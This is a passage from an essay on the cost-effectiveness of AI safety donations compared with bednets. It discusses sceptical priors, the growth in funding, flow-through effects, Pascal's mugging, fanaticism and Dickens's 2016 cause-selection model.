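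The other argument for choosing a population that gives a sceptical prior is that other donors should already have funded any extraordinarily cost-effective opportunity. In 2013, when very little money went to AI risk, Kaas replied that the subject had been easy to overlook. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, guessed that research on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million in 2014.

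*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes an estimate that total spending on AI safety had reached about $9 million by 2017. The amounts listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, though some money appears in the list twice. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work at Coefficient Giving reported commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The workforce has grown more slowly, from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*.

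Spending has therefore risen about 1,800-fold since Tomasik's guess. If risk falls by a fixed amount each time total effort doubles, as in the example about careers, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. Suppose Salamon's eight lives per dollar was right for a field that spent $1 million a year. The figure would now be about 0.0044 lives per dollar, or $225 per life. That is still 22 times as cost-effective as bednets at $5,000 per life, down from 40,000 times. The Pareto prior with an exponent of 1.5 divides a large estimate by about 200 when the error is one order of magnitude, which would be more than enough to put bednets ahead.

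This calculation is rough, and a dollar may also buy more useful research now than in 2009, when nobody had a capable AI system to study. But the claim that donors have overlooked AI safety is no longer credible. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, to help a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, set up an AI safety institute.

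A different explanation for leftover opportunities has replaced Kaas's. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which a member of Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in 2026 to recruit colleagues, argues that money goes unspent because too few people can find and check projects. The writer thinks a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A reader found this hard to believe and named five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million. The writer replied that a good group might still be short of money because it wanted other funders, because nobody had found time to consider its request, or because its extra projects would do some good but less than Coefficient Giving's minimum.

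Only some of these reasons help a donor who is looking for a bargain. If a group is waiting in the queue, outside money lets it start sooner, but Coefficient Giving might have paid for the same work a year later. If a group's next project falls below the minimum, the largest funder in the field has looked at it and thinks it can do more good with its money elsewhere. Tomasik made the general point that the better a charity is, the more likely somebody else would eventually have funded it.

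The gap between money and people may widen. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public. Only part of this is likely to go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) presents a scenario in which annual funding for the field rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. In this scenario, about $20 billion accumulates unspent by 2032, and the field cannot absorb a full year's funding until 2033. The exact figures deserve little weight because the model's total for 2025 is $220 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone says it committed. If the general pattern is right, an extra dollar for established research groups will soon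 add very little.

*We need unhobbled donors* draws the opposite conclusion about money given before the wave arrives, because a dollar in 2026 can pay for early projects and political campaigns that will be too late in 2028. Coefficient Giving also thinks money is worth more today than in two years, since organisations need time to hire and plan. Both may be right about particular projects. But a donor who relies on this argument is claiming to have found something that well-funded specialists missed or could not reach. The donor has to show this for each project, whereas Kaas needed only to claim that the whole subject was neglected.

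### If no charity can be immensely effective

Shulman's charity doomsday argument against the sceptical prior is that a prior ruling out immensely effective charities also implies that humanity has no vast future to protect. Karnofsky replied that an extra dollar today might not help even if the future is vast, but his reply relied on facts about funding. In a comment on Kaas's post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested two changes to the prior that avoid the problem without relying on such facts.

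Beckstead's first change was to count the flow-through effects of every action, meaning its indirect later consequences, as well as the lives it saves directly. On Kaas's figures, each $1,000 spent on the asteroid search lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹¹. If 10²⁴ lives depend on humanity's survival, that saves an expected 10¹³ of them. Spending $1,000 on aid saves one life, so the search looks 10¹³ times better. But the person saved by the aid will work, trade, vote and perhaps raise children, which has some effect on whether humanity survives. If those effects raise the chance of survival by 10⁻¹⁴, the aid also saves an expected 10¹⁰ future lives, and the search is only about 1,000 times better.

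A log-normal prior with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude easily accommodates a charity 1,000 times better than the typical one, since about one charity in 740 is at least that good. Only about one in 10³⁸ is at least 10¹³ times better. But a vast future raises the value of everything at once, so it doesn't require any charity to be astronomically better than the rest, and Shulman's conclusion does not follow.

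The second change was to make the prior describe the value a careful person could have expected from an action given the evidence at the time, instead of the value it turned out to have. If 1,000 identical projects each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives, each has an expected value of 1,000 lives, even though most will save nobody and one or two may save a million. Beckstead compared this to the stock market, where some shares have done far better than others, but that doesn't show that anyone could have picked them in advance. Likewise, the success of smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. But donors can act today on the advantage of vaccinating children in poor countries, because researchers have measured it.

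Beckstead's second change also weakens Karnofsky's evidence. If past successes don't show that an action had a high expected value, past failures don't show that it had a low one either. Anyone who uses the record of grand claims has to judge whether the people who made them could have known better, which is much harder than judging whether they succeeded.

Karnofsky adopted the first change, or something very like it, in his 2013 reply to Kaas. He wrote that his prior was about the merit of an action relative to other possible actions, and so did not give any particular event an extremely low probability. His example compared an action with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives with one that has a 50% chance of saving a single life. The first saves 2 × 10²⁰ times as many lives in expectation. A donor can doubt that ratio without doubting that 10³⁰ people might live, because the calculation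 may overestimate the first action's chance of working, underestimate the second's later effects, or omit other consequences of both. Karnofsky expected that arguments nobody had thought of yet would mostly narrow the gap between the two.

This position is better than the one Kaas was criticising, but it differs slightly from the one in the 2011 posts, which described the value of a donation as something like the number of lives it saves. A prior over lives saved can at least draw on published estimates for health programmes, but nobody has measured the flow-through effects of bednets on the next thousand years, so a prior that includes them has no data to draw on.

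### How far saving a life speeds up history

Kaas had tried to estimate one flow-through effect, the effect on the speed of economic and technological development. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings forward the settlement of space by one month, so one person brings it forward by one 1.2-billionth of a year, or about 26 milliseconds. The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had modelled how many galaxies humanity can still reach, and found that a year's delay puts about one in 6.3 billion permanently out of reach if ships can travel at close to the speed of light. By this estimate, saving a life is worth about 1 ÷ (1.2 billion × 6.3 billion), or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ of humanity's future, which is five orders of magnitude less than the 10⁻¹⁴ in the example above.

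The table compares this with other uses of $1,000. The second and third rows assume that the same 100 million people also change the risk of extinction itself.

| Use of $1,000 | Equivalent cut in the risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Saving one life, counting only the effect on speed | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Saving one life, if the country's people lower the risk by one microdoom in total | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Saving one life, if they lower it by one percentage point in total | 10⁻¹⁰ |
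| Asteroid search, or AI safety on Greaves and MacAskill's figures | 10⁻¹¹ |
| AI safety on Salamon's figures | 10⁻⁶ |

If we count only its effect on speed, aid is 100 million times less cost-effective than the asteroid search, but its effect on risk could be much larger. Aid comes within a factor of 1,000 of the search if a country the size of Egypt or Vietnam changes humanity's chance of survival by just one in a million, which is easy to believe. If the change is one percentage point, aid is ten times better than the search. Salamon's estimate is at least 10,000 times higher than the figure for aid in every row, so counting flow-through effects is no substitute for arguing about whether her estimate is right.

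The table assumes that extra people make humanity safer, but growth could just as well bring dangerous technology sooner. Karnofsky believed that faster development lowers the risk overall. He also objected to Kaas's use of a calculation by Bostrom, in which removing one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. One percentage point sounds small, he argued, but may be fantastically hard to achieve. This is a fair objection to the comparison, and the table avoids it by listing a cost next to each effect.

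For a donor who cares only about people now alive, the effect on speed hardly matters. Kaas supposed that reaching an advanced future one second earlier would save the 1.8 people who die every second. Twenty-six milliseconds would then save about a twentieth of a life, compared with the one life saved directly. (Kaas wrote a fortieth, apparently forgetting to multiply by 1.8.)

Kaas also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the charities that save lives most cheaply today were the best at making humanity safer. Someone who wanted safety through growth would presumably fund growth directly. Beckstead was less sure. He described a range of strategies, from stopping a particular asteroid, through telling powerful people why the far future matters, to helping the poor or educating talented young people. He suspected that global health was not the best strategy in that range, but he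 did not find this totally obvious.

### Why charities may not differ astronomically

Tomasik took the argument from flow-through effects further. He thought that many charities differ by a factor of only 10 to 100 in the good a donor can expect from an extra dollar, and that charities in the same field usually differ by less than a factor of five. He doubted that charities differ by factors of thousands, and he thought a factor of 10³⁰, which he had heard people claim for work on the far future, was almost impossible. He reasoned that everything people do affects the future somehow, so an ordinary charity could be 10³⁰ times less important only if its effects cancelled out almost exactly. He also thought it extremely unlikely that $5 million spent on a seemingly worthless charity would matter less than $1 given to the best one.

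In his worked example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main goal and charity B scores 1. Both have three side effects, which are 10, 40 and −20 for A and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 for B. The ratio between them is then

(1,000 + 10 + 40 − 20) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1) = 147

People also move between causes. If 5% of the people who join a cause that is useless in itself later work for a valuable one, recruiting for the useless cause is about 5% as good as recruiting for the valuable one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, a companion essay, likewise concludes that such effects make vast differences between charities modest.

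The example works because B's side effects are large compared with its main effect. If A scored 10¹⁴ on its main goal and nothing else changed, the ratio would still be more than 10¹³. B's side effects could close a gap that large only if they also reached the far future, and we could not determine the size of those far-future effects from the table above.

*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) objects that effects may multiply instead of adding up. If a charity's total impact is its direct impact *D* times a factor *F* for everything that follows, then

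E[*DF*] = E[*D*] × E[*F*]

and a charity with 1,000 times the direct impact has 1,000 times the expected total. The post derives this from the rule for adding expected values, but the step actually requires *D* and *F* to be independent, and the comparison also requires *F* to have the same average for both charities. That is plausible for two malaria charities, since the people they save will go on to live similar lives. It is less plausible for bednets and AI research, whose later effects have little in common.

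Tomasik's argument is a strong reason to distrust a figure like 10³⁰, but it is no reason to prefer the charity with the lower estimate. He still thought the choice of charity mattered. Suppose that one charity has an expected value of exactly zero and another has 1,000. Further study would almost certainly move the first away from zero and make the ratio smaller, but it is as likely to reveal harm as benefit, so a donor who has to decide now should still choose the second. Even if AI safety were only ten times better than bednets, a donor who wants to do the most good would give it the money.

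### A prior over shares of the risk

Beckstead's comment led Kaas to suggest a prior that describes what share of existential risk a donor could reasonably expect to remove by giving a dollar to a charity, instead of how many healthy years of life the dollar would save. The size of the future then affects every charity equally, so it doesn't change how they compare. Kaas weakly suspected that such a prior would favour direct work on existential risk over somewhat less direct work, and strongly suspected that it would favour direct work over aid. His reason was that few people were working on the main causes of the risk, and many of them had not thought it through. He called the argument vague and sketchy, and the growth in funding since then has weakened it.

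Nobody can remove more than 100% of the risk, so this prior's average cannot be infinite, and it passes Karnofsky's 1/*X* test whatever its shape. The limit also gives a rough idea of where the middle of the prior should be. The world economy produces about $110 trillion a year. If all that activity changed the risk by one percentage point, the average dollar would change it by about 10⁻¹⁶, which comes to $11 billion per microdoom. The asteroid search, at $100 million per microdoom, is about 110 times as cost-effective, and one more career in AI safety, at an estimated $300,000 per microdoom, is about 37,000 times as cost-effective.

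If the prior is log-normal and centred on the average dollar, and the prior's spread and the estimate's error are both one order of magnitude, the corrected estimate for the career has a median of about $57 million per microdoom. Using the mean effect gives about $15 million. A donor who counts only people now alive should pay up to $40 million, so the career is worth funding on the mean but not on the median. The result also depends on the prior's spread, which nobody has measured.

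More examples like the asteroid search would help to measure it, but most existential risks have no base rate from which to calculate what a project achieved. Records of past grants are another possible source, since they could at least show how often projects meet their own goals. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has observed their impact.

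They would be less informative about whether the work would have happened anyway. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a reader called Henry doubted that the AI safety community had made much difference to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because companies have commercial reasons to do that research themselves. Henry also doubted that the research was worth much, having seen no impressive results, but admitted to knowing very little about the field. Another reader thought the field was clearly making progress on its own terms. To estimate what share of the risk a research grant removes, somebody would have to estimate how much later the same results would have come without it, and then how much those results reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

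## Small probabilities of enormous payoffs

Estimating the value of a research grant involves multiplying a tiny number, the share of the risk the grant removes, by a huge payoff. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal bliss is worth more than anything they would give up for it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes that the wager is flawed partly because many rival religions promise eternal bliss.

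Yudkowsky described a version with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. A stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and demands five dollars. The stranger threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the simulation to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that multiplying it by the tiny chance that the threat is real still gives an enormous number of expected deaths.

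### When the expected value has no answer

The problem comes from a standard way of setting priors, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it as a computer program. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at about one in a million. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) returns to the problem with a simpler example. If the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), a sceptic can answer that the mugger's universe would take more than 332 bits to describe, which puts its probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the same answer would require a description about a googol bits long. But a short program can specify a googolplex, so the payoff grows far faster than the probability shrinks.

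A simple series shows what this does to an expected value. Suppose the hypotheses on a list have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If their payoffs are 1.5, 1.5², 1.5³ and so on, their contributions to the expected value are 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, which add up to 3. If the payoffs are 3, 3², 3³ and so on, the contributions are 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on. Each contribution is larger than the one before, so the sum grows without limit. If someone stops adding at some point, most of their total comes from the least likely hypotheses they included. A prior that fails Karnofsky's 1/*X* test has the same problem.

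People often reply that the mugger might just as easily do the opposite of what they promised. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two possibilities to balance exactly, and with stakes this large, the slightest imbalance would determine the choice.

Bostrom published a milder version of Pascal's mugging in 2009, in which the mugger offers 10¹⁸ days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 10⁻¹⁶, so he expects to gain 100 days for a wallet worth one day to him, and he hands it over. Yudkowsky said this missed his point, since he was willing to give a random stranger's story a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. He thought the problem starts only with numbers like a googolplex, not with stakes the size of the visible universe, which has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He later regretted coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people were applying it to any charity with high stakes.

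### Whether an AI safety charity is a mugging

Yudkowsky's main reply was that the probability isn't tiny. He didn't endorse Salamon's 7.7%, but said in *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* that sane people found internet companies on odds like these. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, he agreed with the critics that nobody should build a life around odds of 1 in 10,000, however large the prize, because such plans almost always fail. He argued that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, another project should have a larger chance, and people should work on that one instead.

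Yudkowsky also distrusted the small probabilities that sceptics give. In the 1930s, the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that this isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Yudkowsky saw no physical reason for a figure as low as ten per cent. He suspected that Fermi would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had anticipated Rabi's answer.

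Even if the whole effort has a 7.7% chance, each donor's share of that chance is tiny. On Salamon's figures, $1,000 lowers the risk by about one in a million. Yudkowsky replied that this is true of every large effort that either succeeds or fails. Kaas gave political campaigns and medical research as examples in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. If one of a thousand equally good laboratories is going to find a cure, each has a 0.1% chance, and nobody thinks their funders have been tricked. The same is true of voters, who hardly ever change a result. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* criticises people who put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and conclude that working on it must be a Pascal's wager. A lower probability makes the work proportionally less valuable, but doesn't make it a case of Pascal's mugging.

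This is a good defence of small shares in a promising project, but it does not show that the project is promising. An unnamed commenter replied to Yudkowsky that only the donor's own probability counts. The commenter imagined a swindler who says there is a 50% chance that 10³⁰ people will die unless somebody pays. The listeners don't believe the 50%, but they pay anyway because the stakes are so high. Quoting a respectable probability does not protect donors who privately believe a much lower one.

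The commenter made this point about Salamon's estimate of a 30% chance that current work is what saves us. A donor to the Institute needs to know the chance that humanity survives with the organisation and dies without it. Yudkowsky complained that the commenter was treating one step of the estimate as the whole. He also thought 30% might be too low, since anyone who succeeded would probably owe something to the Institute. The commenter was right that owing something isn't enough, because that person might have succeeded anyway.

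The table keeps Salamon's other three probabilities and the implied cost of $67 million, and changes only the disputed one.

| Chance that this organisation makes the difference | Chance that the effort saves humanity | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 13 | $0.12 |
| 1% | 1 in 390 | $4 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 1,950 | $19 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 390,000 | $3,700 |

A donor whose estimate is about 0.2% is at Yudkowsky's limit of a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. Bednets at $5,000 per life are the better choice only if the estimate is below about 0.00075%. Between those figures, a donor who maximises expected lives would fund the organisation and Yudkowsky would not. Few donors could confidently put their estimate above 0.2%, so the treatment of small probabilities can change a real decision.

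### A ceiling on value

One remedy is a bounded utility function, which limits how much any outcome can count in a decision. Once the value of a mugger's promised payoff is close to that limit, a bigger promise adds little to the case for paying.

Commenters on Kaas's post tried the function 1 − 1/*n*², where *n* is the number of people living good lives. Ten such people give a utility of 0.99, while a 90% chance of any number of people, however large, gives an expected utility of at most 0.9. Somebody with this function would therefore prefer ten certain survivors to a 90% chance of a populated galaxy. Another commenter replied that a better function could also reward other things, such as the share of the possible good that one achieves. That makes the result less extreme, but a donor whose utility has any upper limit must still eventually turn down large gains to avoid small risks.

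*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) raises a stranger objection, which is that a donor with a bounded utility function may need to study ancient Egypt before giving to charity. Suppose that *n* good lives have a utility of *n*/(*n* + 100), and that the donor can create 20 good lives for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 1,000. If nobody else has ever lived, the sure option adds 0.167 in expected utility and the gamble adds 0.091. If 1,000 Egyptians had already lived good lives, the sure option would add only 0.0016 and the gamble 0.0043, so the gamble would be better. The donor's choice can't affect the Egyptians, so it is hard to see why they should matter. Counting only the lives that the donation changes would avoid this problem, but then two donors who each save half a city would together assign their work more value than one donor who saves all of it.

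For AI safety, the level of the ceiling matters most. If it is not far above the value of everyone now alive, the vast future populations in the earlier scenarios add little, and how the charity compares with bednets depends mainly on the present lives each could save.

### Ignoring small chances

Other philosophers would ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Bradley Monton defended this on the grounds that we live only once. The usual argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions, but nobody lives long enough for this to happen with very rare wins. A person who took a one-in-a-million gamble every day for 80 years would have about a 3% chance of ever winning.

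Wilkinson replied that this argument is stronger for decisions about one's own life than for moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and across all of them the rare successes do occur.

The threshold also works badly when many people share a project. Suppose a million equal donors could together give humanity the extra 7.7% chance of survival. Each donor's share is a chance of about one in 13 million. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, nobody gives and the project never starts. They could apply the threshold to the whole project instead, but then they need a rule for what counts as one project. A donor could treat the grant, the organisation or the entire field as the project, and each choice could give a different answer.

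Nobody has found an obvious place for the threshold either. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) proposes a principled reason for having one, but says its exact level would be somewhat arbitrary. Ten years later, *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* noted how little people had discussed where to set it. Wilkinson also objected to the philosopher Nicholas Smith's argument that decision rules must allow a margin of error, so people may treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson's objection was that if the rule for ignoring chances below some small number needs a margin too, people may ignore chances below twice that number, then three times, and eventually any chance, however large.

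### Hanson's penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead. In a world of *X* people, only a few can each decide what happens to all the others, so a random person has roughly a 1/*X* chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. With this penalty, the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

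In a comment on Kaas's post, Yudkowsky applied the penalty to an existential-risk charity with 10⁵⁰ future lives at stake. The prior is then 10⁻⁵⁰. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so the number of bits that would bring the donor to even odds is

log₂(10⁵⁰) = 50 × 3.32 ≈ 166

This is as much evidence as 166 heads in a row from Kaas's magical coin. Yudkowsky wrote that it was "just 166 bits", and another commenter was surprised by the "just", since 166 independent bits is a lot for a novel argument. Yudkowsky conceded that the word was strange, but he meant that it is possible to get this much evidence, whereas nobody could ever see enough to overcome a penalty of one in a googolplex.

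Most of the evidence needed to believe that one can affect an enormous number of future lives has nothing to do with charities. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far share responsibility for 10⁸⁰ future lives. He puts the prior probability of being one of them at about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. But if only people on early Earth have experiences like ours, looking around the room provides that evidence. Believing that one is also among the 10,000 people who contribute most to saving the future takes only about 23 more bits.

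This works only if nobody else has the same experiences. A later civilisation with enormous computers might simulate its ancestors, and the simulated people would experience what the real ones did. They would have little influence on the real future, so Hanson's penalty hardly applies to the hypothesis that we are among them. Evidence that we live at a decisive moment fits both hypotheses equally well, so it can't offset the heavy penalty on the hypothesis that we really do. Yudkowsky therefore wrote in his comment on Kaas's post that after a moderate amount of evidence, the likeliest explanation is that we live in a simulation. He added that a truly effective charity would then make the most heavily simulated parts of history pleasant, perhaps by paying for better meals at decision theory conferences, and that he expected Karnofsky to reject this conclusion too.

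*Pascal's Muggle* is less definite, since Yudkowsky wrote there that the penalty doesn't force anyone to believe in simulations when the stakes are only 10⁸⁰. The difference depends on a question he set aside, whether finding oneself on early Earth is evidence for simulations. If it is, and there would be 10²⁰ simulated copies of each real person, then our experiences are 10²⁰ times more common in a world with simulations, and the prior odds against that world would have to be even longer to outweigh this evidence. But the donor's influence might still be large, since dividing 10⁸⁰ lives by 10²⁰ copies leaves 10⁶⁰.

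For larger numbers, no evidence can persuade a sceptic who applies the penalty. Yudkowsky imagined a mugger who tears open the sky to prove the claim and is still told that the evidence is insufficient. He also imagined a physicist who explains dark energy with simple equations that fit all the data. A colleague rejects them because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, and therefore that we could affect that many. The result is almost as odd if the sceptic instead multiplies the probability by the payoff. Evidence that favours the mugger's claim by a billion to one raises the expected value of paying to a billion lives, whatever number the mugger named, so the sceptic hands over the five dollars while still practically certain that the mugger is lying.

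Hanson's penalty has to be combined with the older penalty for complexity, because if each of infinitely many scenarios contributes one expected life, the total is still infinite. Yudkowsky called the combination his best current idea and said the problem was wide open. Kaas noticed that Hanson's penalty also depends on a disputed theory of how to reason about one's place in the universe, so the mugging returns if a donor gives even a small probability to that theory being wrong.

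### Allowing for one's own mistakes

Karnofsky's formula, which shrinks a rough estimate more the larger it is, was another answer to the mugger. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell considered a related answer in his dialogue *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), in which Pascal plans for his next mugging by allowing for errors in his own probabilities.

Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that Pascal can't tell which is which. Whatever he guesses, the average chance that a mugger is honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate, then offers just enough for his wallet to make the trade look 50% profitable. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer has a true expected value of 0.75 wallets, so he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about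 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers who look least trustworthy.

Russell then assumed that the true probability is typically within two orders of magnitude of 10⁻¹⁶ and that Pascal's estimates are typically off by three. He argued that such errors lead to overestimates, because a mistake ten times too high adds more to an average than one ten times too low takes away. He had in mind donors choosing between bednets and "magical machines" that would benefit far more people. His corrections seem to contain an error, though, because they match a calculation that uses the inverse of the remaining variance (0.36) instead of the variance itself (2.77).

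| Pascal's estimate | Russell's correction | Correction with the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Divide by about 5,000 | Divide by 9 |
| 10⁻¹² | Divide by 225 | Multiply by 2.6 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | Multiply by about 1,500 | Multiply by about 900,000 |

With the right variance, Pascal should raise most of his estimates, because the small chance that the true probability is much higher than he thinks dominates the average. Allowing for error therefore protects him even less than Russell supposed. Either way, as Russell stressed, the correction is finite, so a mugger can outweigh it by offering more.

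### The case for accepting such bets

Wilkinson accepted the conclusion that the other philosophers were trying to avoid. He called it fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure good. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds run on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

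Wilkinson defended fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. One of his arguments, taken from Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems clearly better. A very slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still, and so on. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a 0.0001% cut in its probability. Wilkinson admitted that some readers would find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

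He thought his next argument was stronger. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either change their ranking of two gambles when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, or let tiny differences in probability outweigh any difference in payoff. In the second case, a trivial benefit can be at least as good as an astronomical one that is imperceptibly less likely.

Most people object that it is absurd to let someone die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an enormous payoff. Wilkinson replied that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being false as on one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These are mistakes, but they involve probabilities that come up in ordinary life. They show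 that people shouldn't round 1% down to zero, but they don't show that a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ should determine any decision.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney took a position between the two. He argued that nobody can consistently satisfy the intuition against such gambles in full generality. According to a summary of the paper, a person who tries will accept a series of trades that each look like an improvement and end up with something they consider worse than what they started with. Tarsney suggested permissivism rather than a requirement to take the gambles. On this view, some sure goods and long shots have no ranking, so a donor may reasonably choose either. This suits a donor who distrusts both Wilkinson's conclusion and the alternatives, but it doesn't help them choose between bednets and a real long shot.

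### How much of the case depends on tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the strongest objections to giving the far future priority. In an earlier paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney examined how serious this objection is. He found a strong case for working on the far future if people simply maximise expected value, but that case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs on some views of how the world works.

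On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, if 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, $100 spent on AI safety saves an expected 100 lives, against 0.025 for bednets. A donor who gives that future only a 1% chance, and assumes there will otherwise be no future people, still expects to save about one life, 40 times as many as with bednets. This donor can ignore space settlement and digital minds. The estimate still depends on a small probability, because the donation lowers the risk by only one in a trillion, but that is mainly because $100 is a small part of a $1 billion effort. Even the whole effort, however, lowers the risk by only 1 in 100,000, far below Yudkowsky's limit of 1 in 2,000. With these cautious inputs, his defence of AI safety as a project with a fair chance of success fails, and the donor has to accept a low chance of success.

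Including the largest futures, such as a Milky Way with 10⁴⁵ digital lives, creates a different problem, because even a minute chance of one can outweigh everything else. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The mugger's argument relies not on magic but on plausible facts about the long-term future and the slight chance that an everyday act affects it. If buying the pint had a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving those 10⁴⁵ lives, it would be worth 100,000 lives in expectation. A donor who bases decisions on the largest futures cannot refuse the pint merely because the chance is small, and has to compare it with whatever else the same money might do for those futures.

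## What full models found when they applied a prior

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could write down a prior good enough to calculate with. A few people have since built full models, some of them to decide where to donate.

### Dickens's model of 2016

Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, published a spreadsheet that compares cash transfers, bednets, campaigns against factory farming and AI safety research. For each input, the user enters a range that they are 80% confident contains the true value. The spreadsheet converts these ranges into an estimate with a measure of its uncertainty, then combines it with a log-normal prior. Dickens gave the prior a spread of half an order of magnitude, which he had chosen earlier after looking at health data. Results are expressed as multiples of the direct benefit of giving the same money as cash through GiveDirectly.

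He gave animal advocacy a prior median of 10 units and effects on the far future a prior median of 100. He also tried a median of 1 for everything.

| Option | Adjusted estimate, Dickens's priors | Adjusted estimate, all medians 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal advocacy | 20,000 | 240 |
| AI safety research | 10,000 | 119 |
| Persuading AI researchers to care about animals | 100,000 | 1,376 |

The third option led because of an arithmetic error, which Dickens reported less than three weeks after publishing. The error had put the option's raw estimate off by several orders of magnitude. The corrected figure was slightly below the one for AI safety.

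Before the adjustment, the estimate for AI safety was about 100 times as high as the one for animal advocacy. Afterwards, it was half as high as the one for animal advocacy, because it was much more uncertain. Dickens had expected AI safety to rank higher, but he wrote that it would be silly to build a model and then not change his mind.

The table also shows that the estimate for AI safety had little effect on the result. Lowering the prior median from 100 to 1 divided the result by 84, and would have divided it by 100 if the donor had ignored the estimate completely. Under the usual formula, this means the estimate had about 4% of the weight and the prior had the rest. A reader complained that the model left out the risk of humanity dying out later, which could lower the value of the future by orders of magnitude. Dickens replied that 10⁵⁴ and 10⁵⁵ don't look very different after the adjustment.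 With a weight of 4%, a tenfold change in the estimate changes the result by about 9%, and a millionfold change by about 70%.

The assumed error affects the result far more than the raw estimate does. Dickens's earlier, simpler comparison gave AI safety an adjusted figure of 225. Multiplying the raw estimate by ten would raise that to about 260, while cutting the error from two orders of magnitude to one would raise it to 100 million. In the full model, Dickens put his uncertainty about how much work it takes to prevent an unfriendly AI at 1.7 orders of magnitude. AI safety overtook animal advocacy if he cut that to about 1, or if he widened the prior from half an order of magnitude to three, which he thought was far too wide.

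Moral assumptions could also reverse the ranking. One possible future in the model is a universe filled with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. For a donor who doesn't consider that future good, AI safety came out about twice as good as The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals. Counting a chicken's suffering at a hundredth of a human's did not change the ranking.

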